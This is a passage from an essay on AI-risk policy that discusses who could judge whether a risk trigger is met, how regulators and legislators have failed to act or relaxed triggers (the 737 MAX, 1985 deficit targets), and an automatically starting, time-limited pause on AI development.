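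The parties could also name a judge in advance, but they may not trust the same one. The most informative event for the sceptics would be superforecasters changing their minds about AI risk. Among events due by 2030, the concerned group would learn most from respected alignment researchers changing theirs. Each side would probably need to choose some of the members of a panel.

Regulators may not act even when they have a clear estimate of the risk. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, far more than the agency's standards allow. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people.

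Legislators can also change a trigger when it is close to being met. In 1985 Congress set yearly targets for the federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. It relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when the cuts would have been very large. Anthropic similarly dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks.

A trigger is harder to evade if the restriction starts automatically and its opponents need a new vote to lift it. In return, sceptics could reasonably ask for a fixed end date. If the pause expired after six months unless Congress renewed it, a false alarm would delay AI by six months at most, and the two sides could argue about what the finding meant during the pause.
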